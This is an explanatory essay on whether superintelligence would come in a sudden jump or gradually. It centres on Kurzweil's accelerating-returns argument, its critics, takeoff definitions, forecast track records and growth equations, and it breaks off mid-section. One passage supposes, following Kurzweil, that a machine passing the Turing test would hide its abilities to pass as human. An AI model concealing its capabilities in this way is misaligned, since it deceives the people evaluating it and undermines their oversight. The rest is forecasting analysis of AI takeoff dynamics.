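# Would superintelligence arrive in a sudden jump or gradually? Kurzweil's information argument and its rivals

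## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean in this dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, define it as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how it will unfold. Some expect an abrupt leap, perhaps within days. Others expect very fast progress, possibly faster than anything in economic history, but with no single step far larger than the one before.

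Much of that disagreement is real. A good part of it, though, comes from people using "sudden", "fast", "hard" and "singularity" for different things.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation in which the two discussed how technology kept speeding up, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark was about technological change in general and did not mention intelligent machines.

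In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His argument doesn't establish how long each round of redesign would take, and much of the later dispute is about that.

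Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted both men in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and tied the word "singularity" to machines. He saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be quick, probably quicker than any earlier technical revolution, and thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers.

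Vinge distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a qualitatively different mind, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it. A dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand subjective years. He thought many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

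The inventor Ray Kurzweil then gave the idea its best-known popular form in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicts superhuman intelligence based on the exponential growth of information technology.

In mathematics, a growth formula with a singularity can go to infinity at a finite date, and people sometimes assume that believers in the technological singularity expect something similar. In a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the analogy more modestly, as a place where some regularity is lost but not necessarily where anything becomes infinite.

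### Three claims under one name

Most uses of "the singularity" refer to a period of technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow, but they differ in other ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that people can use them to forecast with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

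Vinge represents the event horizon view. On this view, human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from the present. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart.

Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school, which holds that once a mind can improve minds, each gain in intelligence helps produce the next. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that this process produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

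Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these ideas together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law (the long-running, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts the event horizon claim that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim that progress should leave the old curve once faster minds are doing the work.

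Only the strong form of the intelligence explosion gives any reason to expect a jump. A smooth exponential is nearly the opposite of a jump. The event horizon is a claim about what people can foresee, and it could be true of a change that took fifty years. So if someone believes in the singularity, you still know very little about whether they expect a jump.

### Leaving the trend

The term "takeoff" is also ambiguous. *AI Takeoff*, an archived entry from the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous and distributed acceleration. Both sources combine how abrupt the change is with how widely it is spread, although the two can vary independently. Someone who expects a smooth acceleration inside a single company fits neither of Christiano's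 descriptions, and neither does someone who expects five companies to make an abrupt advance in the same month.

The dispute over "sudden" and "gradual" involves at least four questions: whether progress departs from its earlier trend, how long the transition to superintelligence takes, whether one project or many make that transition, and whether the change is in laboratory systems or in the wider world.

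A discontinuity, or jump, is a gain far above the earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which it wrote to study past technologies. The size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the gain since the last reading, minus the years that actually passed. The group counts a jump of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years as large.

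Suppose AI systems have been gaining 10 points a year on some test and now score 100. In one future, a new system adds 100 points overnight, after which the old pace of 10 a year resumes. The overnight gain equals ten years of progress at the old pace, so it is a ten-year discontinuity. (If the 100 points had taken a full year to arrive, the figure would be nine.) In another future, the yearly gain rises to 15 points in the first year and by 5 more each year after that, until it reaches 50 in the eighth year and stays there.

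| End of year | Score with an overnight jump | Score with a gentle speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 210 | 115 |
| 3 | 230 | 160 |
| 5 | 250 | 225 |
| 6 | 260 | 265 |
| 8 | 280 | 360 |

On the gentle path, each year's gain is at most half a year ahead of the previous year's pace, so by this measure the path contains no real jump. It still overtakes the other path in year 6, and from year 8 it climbs five times as fast as the old trend did. A jump is a one-off departure from trend, so a path with a jump can end up lower than a path without one.

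The result depends on frequent readings. If nobody had run the test between year 0 and year 8, the gentle path would show up as a single gain of 260 points. That would be 26 years of progress in 8 years, an 18-year discontinuity produced entirely by the gap in the data. AI Impacts excludes some points from its count where it suspects that earlier readings are missing. It also uses judgement to reconsider the trend at each new reading. It generally keeps the old trend after one surprising gain, and starts a new, faster one after two in a row.

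### How long, and in how many hands

Speed here means how much calendar time the transition takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence and distinguished a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. These categories are approximate, and weeks fall between them. Vinge had earlier distinguished soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors.

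These sets of terms do not match. A three-year transition is soft in Vinge's terms and moderate in Bostrom's, and many people who say they expect a slow takeoff have about three years in mind.

A forecast's starting point matters as much as whether it is called sudden or gradual. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examines how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The period he measures therefore ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's begins. One forecaster could say "five years" and another "five weeks" about the same sequence of events, and both could be right because they are measuring different parts of it.

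How many projects would reach superintelligence is a separate question, and it was central to a long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, both expect change to become very fast eventually, but Yudkowsky argued for a sudden leap by a system improving itself in one place, while Hanson argued for a more gradual process spread across many places. The site also says Yudkowsky has since come to think that human researchers' ordinary improvements to AI might produce big enough leaps before self-improvement begins. If so, even a hard takeoff would not depend on Good's loop.

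Whether progress is continuous does not determine whether one laboratory gets far ahead of the rest. If progress is smooth but fast enough, a three-month lead could give a laboratory as large an advantage in capability as a ten-year lead once did. A sudden jump might be easy to copy, in which case no laboratory would stay ahead for long.

### In the laboratory or in the world

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. A system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. People then build it into widely used products, and later it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish takeoff, which is how quickly capabilities improve, from diffusion, which is how quickly existing capabilities change the economy. Either can be fast without the other. A laboratory might go from human-level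 to far superhuman systems in months while the world outside looked much the same, or modest improvements might spread so quickly that society changed a great deal.

Christiano's much-quoted test measures a takeoff by its effect on the world. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. An economy that grows at 3% a year needs about 23 years to double, so even the "slow" outcome would be extraordinary. It counts as slow because the world would get several years of already very strange growth before growth became explosive.

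Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked whether history contains anything faster by this standard, meaning a doubling of output in some number of years with no earlier doubling in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, as he notes for the older case, so this is weak evidence, but it does suggest that growth has at least once sped up without the slower doubling first.

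The test has a weakness as a measure of what happens inside AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can improve steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to show up in the total. Imagine that AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stands still. Total output goes from 100 to 109, then to 199, then to 1,099. When the first one-year doubling begins, the world economy has grown by only about a tenth, so no four-year doubling has come before it. The takeoff therefore counts as fast, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

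### Fast without a jump

Christiano is the clearest example of someone who expects enormous change but denies a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes him as expecting AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before AI that is incredibly powerful. He thinks the earlier systems might bring economic growth of, say, 50% a year and the later ones 100%, and that the gap between them will probably last years, not months or decades. At 50% a year, the world economy would double in about twenty months. AISafety.info reports that he also thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely". He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrive.

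When Vinge sorted the literature in 2005, he put Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under soft takeoff, although people often cite Kurzweil as predicting a sudden break.

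## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of information technology

Kurzweil bases his case for superintelligence on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the case and is available online at the Kurzweil Library. *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary reissue of three older essays, goes through the law point by point. *A singularity q + a* (2005) gives most of the numbers and dates.

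### The argument in eight steps

1. Evolution accumulates ordered information. By "order" Kurzweil means information that fits a purpose, such as survival. Doubling the size of a data file adds no order, and a simpler theory can have more of it than a complicated one. He divides history into six epochs according to what carries the information: atoms and molecules, then DNA, brains, technology, a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally matter throughout the universe.
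2. Each stage supplies tools for the next. DNA let evolution keep a record of its experiments. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and built them by hand, and later engineers used those computers to design better ones. Each round therefore takes less time than the one before.
3. Every method runs out, but the trend continues. A method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. As it nears its limit, research money moves to a replacement. Computing had gone through five such methods by 2005: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Joined end to end, the S-curves make one long exponential.
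4. Whatever becomes an information technology inherits this growth. Kurzweil expected that to include medicine, manufacturing and eventually everything of value.
5. Computers will pass the brain's capacity. He puts a functional equivalent of the brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020 and a thousand times more by 2030.
6. Brain scanning also improves exponentially, so researchers will work out the brain's methods and engineers will build them into machines. Human-level AI arrives by 2029. His test for it is Alan Turing's, in which judges who converse by text can't tell the machine from a person.
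7. These machines combine human pattern recognition with electronic speed, exact memory and the ability to share what they know. They can also redesign themselves, in shorter and shorter cycles.
8. In 2045 the machine intelligence created in that one year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

### What the doublings add up to

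In 2005 Kurzweil held that the power of information technology doubled about every year, whether measured by capacity, bandwidth or price-performance (how much computing a dollar buys). Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. The total never more than doubles in a single year. But each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so anyone watching the absolute amounts sees almost no change for a long time and then a great deal at once. He illustrates this with a lake where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner goes on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later.

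Kurzweil gives a slower rate for technical progress as a whole. He claims that the pace at which new fundamental methods appear doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. This figure is right if each whole decade is counted at the pace reached by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. (If the pace rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.) Either way, about half of the century's progress falls in its last ten years, which people living then would call an explosion even though the curve has no break in it.

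The 2045 date comes from a threshold that Kurzweil chose. He put the capacity of all human brains at about 10^26 calculations per second and looked for the year in which new machines would add a billion times that. Had he chosen a million times, the date would have been several years earlier. *The Singularity Is Near* assumes spending of about a trillion dollars a year, which means that $1,000 would have to buy 10^26 calculations per second. Twenty-five yearly doublings from his 2020 forecast of 10^16 reach only about 3 × 10^23, some 300 times short, so the date works only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil claims that it does, because as a technology gets cheaper, more money goes into improving it and the growth rate rises.

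### Where Kurzweil stands on suddenness

Kurzweil denies that growth breaks at any point. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that growth rates will look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century but will stay finite. In *Epilogue* (2005), from the same book, he asks whether the singularity will happen in an instant, and answers that computation, memory and intelligence will reach vast levels but never infinite ones. This doesn't quite rule out a sudden jump, since finite growth could still happen within a week.

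In the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil says we will reach the singularity through many small steps, each of which looks modest and harmless, rather than in "some single great leap forward". In the reissued essays, he describes these steps as thousands of product releases, each the next generation of some company's products. He has also called the change a "gradual shift" from biological to nonbiological intelligence, because he expects people to merge with the machines bit by bit.

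Kurzweil's most specific argument against a jump concerns the period just after a machine passes the Turing test. In a later chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. He argues that they wouldn't get very far, even with the plans of the brain, and that making them think faster wouldn't solve the problem. A machine that has only just passed the test is in roughly their position. It still has to acquire the skills and knowledge of trained engineers, so passing the test doesn't immediately bring "hyper development speeds". He expects a period of consolidation after 2029, and the enormous expansion only in the 2040s.

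In Kurzweil's account, self-improvement doesn't produce a jump either. Human designers would eventually become too slow to sustain the acceleration, so machines take over the work and the acceleration continues. He says his formula predicts exactly this ever-faster cycle of redesign. Yudkowsky argues that the same handover should make progress depart from the earlier trend. Kurzweil's main support for his version is that acceleration continued on the same trend when technology took over from biological evolution, so his argument depends heavily on whether that trend is real.

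People understandably still cite Kurzweil for a sudden jump. His first chapter calls the singularity "an acute and abrupt break in the continuity of progress". He is describing how it appears from our present, limited point of view, but the phrase is easy to quote without that qualification. Two parts of the chapter open with epigraphs that predict a jump more directly. In one, the futurist Michael Anissimov expects "a fundamental discontinuity" once a transhuman intelligence starts improving itself, and in the other, Vinge warns of a runaway that might come in the blink of an eye. Kurzweil prints both without saying that his own view differs. He also imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour. Readers may also expect a jump because the word "singularity" suggests infinity and he gives it a single date.

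Kurzweil uses the "knee of the curve" to mean the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. If a quantity that doubles yearly is plotted over ten years, the curve seems to bend at about year seven. If it is plotted over twenty years, the first ten look flat and the bend appears at about year seventeen. In 2005 Kurzweil thought technology was beginning to reach the knee. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the start of the steep part in the early 2020s. Either date could look like the knee on a graph covering a suitable range of years.

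Kevin Kelly turned this into an objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", arguing that wherever you stand on an exponential curve, the explosive part seems to lie just ahead. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Densities at an event horizon are finite but high enough to make it hard to see past. This reply addresses infinity but doesn't explain why the horizon should lie in the 2040s. A horizon of that kind also moves with the observer, like the limit of visibility in fog.

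### Is the long acceleration real?

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration across all of history is a set of charts. Each plots how long ago a series of milestones happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time from each milestone to the next. On logarithmic scales the points fall near a straight line. Because readers might suspect him of choosing convenient events, he added fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan. These lists show the same line with more scatter.

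The agreement among the fifteen lists is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. The next milestone after any event has to happen before the present, so the gap can never be longer than the time since the event. This limit alone keeps half of the chart empty. If someone also picks 28 milestones spread evenly over a logarithmic timescale, from ten billion years ago to fifty years ago, each will be about half as old as the one before it. Each gap will then be about half the time from the earlier milestone to the present, and the points will form a straight line whatever the events were. People who compile such lists probably do something like this unintentionally, because they know recent history in far more detail. On Kurzweil's chart, the wheel and writing share a place, while the telephone, the computer and the personal computer get three places within about a century. Either a real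 acceleration or a bias towards recent events would produce this pattern, so we can't distinguish them by comparing fifteen lists that share the bias.

The lists aren't fully independent either. Two of the fifteen belong to Theodore Modis, a physicist who had already combined thirteen of the others into 28 clusters of events. Kurzweil presents those clusters as confirming his trend. But in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve (an S-curve) to the milestones and judged the logistic curve the better choice. On that fit, the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate, and change would slow down from then on. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the same data can support both forecasts, and the charts are weaker evidence for Kurzweil's forecast than he takes them to be. Modis may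 also be wrong about the future, since his dates suffer from the same selection problem and change has not obviously slowed since 2002.

The evidence from computing is much better because people can measure its progress. Price-performance has grown roughly exponentially since at least the 1880s, through several changes of hardware, and the wars and depressions of the twentieth century barely affected the trend. Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to give way to a sixth method, three-dimensional molecular computing. That hasn't happened, yet price-performance has kept growing, largely because of specialised chips that do many calculations in parallel. Although he named the wrong successor, he was right that some technology would sustain the growth. This fits his claim that he can forecast the overall trend but not individual projects, much as one can predict a gas's temperature but not the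 path of a single molecule.

The pattern of new S-curves replacing old ones may not hold outside computing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* gives transport as an example of a technology that stopped accelerating. Airliners fly no faster now than in the 1960s. Research money went into faster ones, and Concorde flew, but no new S-curve replaced the old one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He shares much of Kurzweil's ethical outlook but sees technological progress as a few fragile victories that could easily have gone the other way. If he's right, a long run of successful replacements in one field is partly luck, and people notice the runs that lasted more than those that ended early.

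### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity is uncertain, but what machines would do with that capacity is a harder problem. He gives 10^16 calculations per second as his main figure, notes that some estimates are a hundred times lower, and in *Epilogue* allows a range up to 10^19. At one doubling a year, a thousandfold error moves the date at which machines match the brain by only ten years.

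An example in *The Singularity is Nearer* shows how much faster computers have become, though Kurzweil uses it for a different purpose. In 1959 researchers at RAND introduced the General Problem Solver, a program that built proofs by combining axioms. If it can choose from ten axioms at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10^20 possible sequences. Even at one sequence per operation, a computer of the time, running 100,000 operations a second, would have needed over 30 million years to try them all. A Google cloud machine from 2023 could do it in about four seconds.

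To find a proof of thirty steps, the program must search ten billion times as many sequences as for a proof of twenty, which takes about 33 more doublings of computing power. At one doubling a year, 33 years of exponential growth would make the proofs ten steps longer. Measured by the length of its proofs, the program's intelligence would grow slowly and steadily, with no explosion.

Kurzweil describes a related problem with the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, did as well as human doctors in a 1979 evaluation. But programmers who corrected one mistake in such a system tended to cause others. A program with n rules has 2^n − 1 combinations of rules that might go wrong, which is 1,023 for ten rules and about a billion for thirty. Faster hardware does little to help people find the bad combinations. AI made much better use of extra computing once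 researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples. So computing power can produce large gains in ability, but how large depends on the method. Kurzweil's "billion times more powerful" refers to the number of calculations, which doesn't measure what anyone could achieve with them.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because science would have to accelerate massively. Their reason, quoted in The Dish's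 *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. They call this the "complexity brake".

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his book and had cited only an essay from 2001. The first of his two substantial replies concerned software. He cited a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. This shows that software can improve quickly, at least on a well-defined problem where everyone agrees what counts as a solution, but nobody had such a benchmark for general intelligence.

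He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome has to contain it. The reissued essays give an earlier version of the calculation, in which the genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and compresses to perhaps 23 million bytes, less than a large piece of office software. The brain's wiring is vastly more complicated than that, but it grows from compact instructions, partly at random, and then organises itself through experience.

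This is a good answer to the claim that the brain's complexity is unlimited, but a weaker one to Allen's claim about time. A short program can be extremely hard to understand, and the genome operates inside a cell and a growing body whose chemistry researchers would also have to understand.

Later events have partly contradicted both of them. Neuroscientists are nowhere near a complete working model of the human brain, as Allen and Greaves expected. But AI has advanced enormously because engineers built it from scratch, by training large networks, loosely inspired by neurons, on huge amounts of text and other data. The complexity brake slowed a kind of research that turned out not to be essential. Kurzweil's step from computing to intelligence looks stronger than it did in 2011, although brain scanning, which he thought would supply the methods, contributed little.

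### How the dated forecasts have fared

Kurzweil made enough dated forecasts that we can test more than the general direction of his method's predictions. He made the life-expectancy forecast below in about 2001, when he was 53, and the others in 2005.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supercomputer reaches 10^16 calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
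| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | 2020 | Missed; roughly a hundredth of that in 2023 |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | About 2011 | Missed; in the United States it rose by less than two years over the whole decade |
| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases | 2010s | Missed |
| Effective models of every region of the brain | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Cheap tabletop devices make almost any product | 2020s | No sign of it so far |
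| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; machines have passed easier versions |

Kurzweil's forecasts about computers did better than his forecasts about bodies and objects, which is a problem for his claim that whatever becomes an information technology inherits exponential growth. Genome sequencing is the clearest case. Kurzweil reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%, or roughly 33,000-fold, which is faster than the fall in the cost of computing. Life expectancy has not improved at anything like that rate. Reading a genome is an information problem, but curing a disease also requires testing drugs in living people, which takes years however cheap the data becomes.

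Sometimes both Kurzweil and his opponents were wrong. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would arrive in five to ten years and would work by switching off a gene in fat cells. Semaglutide won American approval as an obesity treatment in 2021, eighteen years after the conference, which was later than Kurzweil predicted and much earlier than Watson did. It also works differently from the drugs they described, by imitating a gut hormone that reduces appetite.

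Scores for Kurzweil's forecasts as a whole depend heavily on who grades them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, later had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They marked about a quarter as true or weakly true and about two-thirds as false or weakly false. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different years. But forecasters are generous judges of their own work, and the 2019 predictions also looked further ahead. Many of the failed predictions came true later than he expected.

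Kurzweil's later figures correct the yearly doubling, the most important number to check in his argument. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as when his 2005 book came out. Eighteen yearly doublings would have given about 262,000 times as much, or 23 times the reported growth. The reported growth equals one doubling about every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. At that rate, computing per dollar still multiplies by about 180 in a decade and six million in thirty years, compared with about 1,000 and a billion under yearly doubling.

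The evidence for his claim that the growth rate keeps rising is mixed. According to the older essays, the doubling time fell from three years in about 1900 to two years in about 1950 and then to one. The 2024 figures imply an average of about twenty months between 1959 and 2005 and sixteen months since. Growth therefore sped up somewhat, but it never settled at the one-year doubling time that he took as his starting point in 2005. The 2045 threshold required a doubling time well below a year, and improvements in price-performance alone won't reach it on schedule, though higher spending could make up some of the difference. Kurzweil has kept the date but changed what it refers to. In 2024 he describes the singularity as the point at which people will have expanded their own minds many millions of times by connecting them to computers.

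### The 2029 forecast and the years after it

In 1999 Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029. The forecast was eccentric then, but it has held up better than his others. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected human-level AI in about 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and at one point to 2026, which, he notes, put him among the slower forecasters. His date falls between two forecasts listed on Metaculus in July 2026, which were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a more demanding one.

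Whether machines have already passed the Turing test depends on the rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73% of five-minute conversations when the model was told to play a human character. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much stricter rules, including interviews of two hours each, and Kurzweil himself says their version is far harder than most. A system that passes a five-minute test may still fail a much longer interview with a suspicious expert.

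Kurzweil's forecast about ageing has been less stable. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he said that by roughly 2032 scientific progress would give people back a full year of life for each year they lived. Twenty-four years earlier, he had expected much the same by about 2011, so the forecast date is now about twenty-one years later.

Kurzweil's later view of the Turing test also weakens one of his reasons for expecting a gradual transition. In the shopping-mall argument, he assumed that a machine that passed the test would resemble an average educated person, with years of learning still ahead of it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he writes that such a machine would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide its abilities to pass as a person, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would give it away. If most fields include chip design and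 programming, the machine would not need years of learning before it could start improving its successors, and the old reason for expecting a quiet decade or so after 2029 largely disappears. Kurzweil still places self-improving AI in the 2030s and the singularity in 2045. Nanotechnology and the work of connecting brains to computers now fill most of the gap, and these are the kinds of forecast he has most often dated too early.

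## The growth equations that separate a jump from fast continuous growth

Kurzweil expects machine researchers to continue the past acceleration, while Yudkowsky expects them to depart from it. Since the 1980s, several people have expressed such expectations as equations, which make it easier to see what the disagreement depends on.

In some of these equations, the growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hardly anyone thinks a real machine will reach infinity, but the curve passes every finite level before that date and does most of its growing just before it, so these equations come closest to describing a jump. In others, growth keeps speeding up without the quantity ever reaching infinity. All the curves are smooth, so frequent enough measurements would show no break in any of them.

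### Moravec's model and Kurzweil's objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out a model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = exp(W). For example, if one discovery halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the circuits that fit on a chip, computers become four times as effective.

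How V grows depends on who produces the knowledge. If a fixed number of people add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. The percentage growth rate of V then equals V, so dV/dt = V^2. The solution is V = −1/t, where t starts negative and rises to zero, and the speed becomes infinite at t = 0.

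Moravec thought the most realistic model was a mixture in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Computer speed still becomes infinite in a finite time, with little early warning. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the infinity, the growth rate is less than 1% above that pace. It is twice that pace two years before, and about 35 times that pace one month before.

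Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker assumptions, but V = exp(√W) still led to an infinity, and so, to his surprise, did V = W^2. Growth became merely exponential only when he assumed V = W.

Kurzweil objected to the infinity in an exchange of letters with Moravec and Vinge that appeared in 2003. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil also argued that exponential gains in processing often produce only linear gains in knowledge. In an extreme example, the General Problem Solver needed ten billion times as much searching for ten more steps of proof.

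If knowledge grows only with the logarithm of computing power, the feedback is much weaker. Kurzweil's alternative, with x for the growing quantity, is dx/dt = x(1 + log x), using natural logarithms. One way to read the equation is that x computers are at work, each with productivity 1 + log x. Starting from x = 1, a thousandfold increase in computing makes the percentage growth rate about eight times higher, compared with a thousand times higher in Moravec's all-computer model. Setting u = log x gives du/dt = 1 + u, so if x starts at 1, u = e^t − 1 and x = exp(e^t − 1). This is double exponential growth, which keeps speeding up, but x is finite at every date.

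### Three curves with the same beginning

The table compares Kurzweil's curve with an ordinary exponential and with Moravec's equation dx/dt = x^2. All three start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate.

| Time | Exponential, e^t | Double exponential, exp(e^t − 1) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
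| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | – |
| 3 | 20.1 | 194 million | – |

At t = 0.1 the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by about 0.0002. At t = 0.5, halfway to the hyperbola's infinity, they differ by about 4%, which is less than the error in most attempts to measure AI capability. A forecaster with good data up to that point could easily see that growth was faster than exponential, but could not tell whether the quantity would be 5.57 or infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil's long-run charts may show acceleration, but they are not enough to distinguish his equation from Moravec's.

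The hyperbola looks less like a jump than its reputation suggests. If the infinity lies 100 months after the start and someone takes a reading every month, the readings for months 97, 98 and 99 are 33, 50 and 100. The last gain equals three months of progress at the previous month's pace, which makes it a discontinuity of two months by the measure that AI Impacts uses. The gain exceeds anything one would expect from the earlier readings only in the final interval, which ends at the infinity and would last one day if the readings were daily.

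### From research effort to a growth exponent

A loop in which better AI makes AI research more productive could follow any of these curves, or none of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better AI may not help with the part of research that holds progress back, and that more research may not produce better AI. Deriving a growth law requires an assumption about how research effort turns into progress.

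Recent work takes that assumption from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed the equation dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), in which A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ and β represent obstacles.

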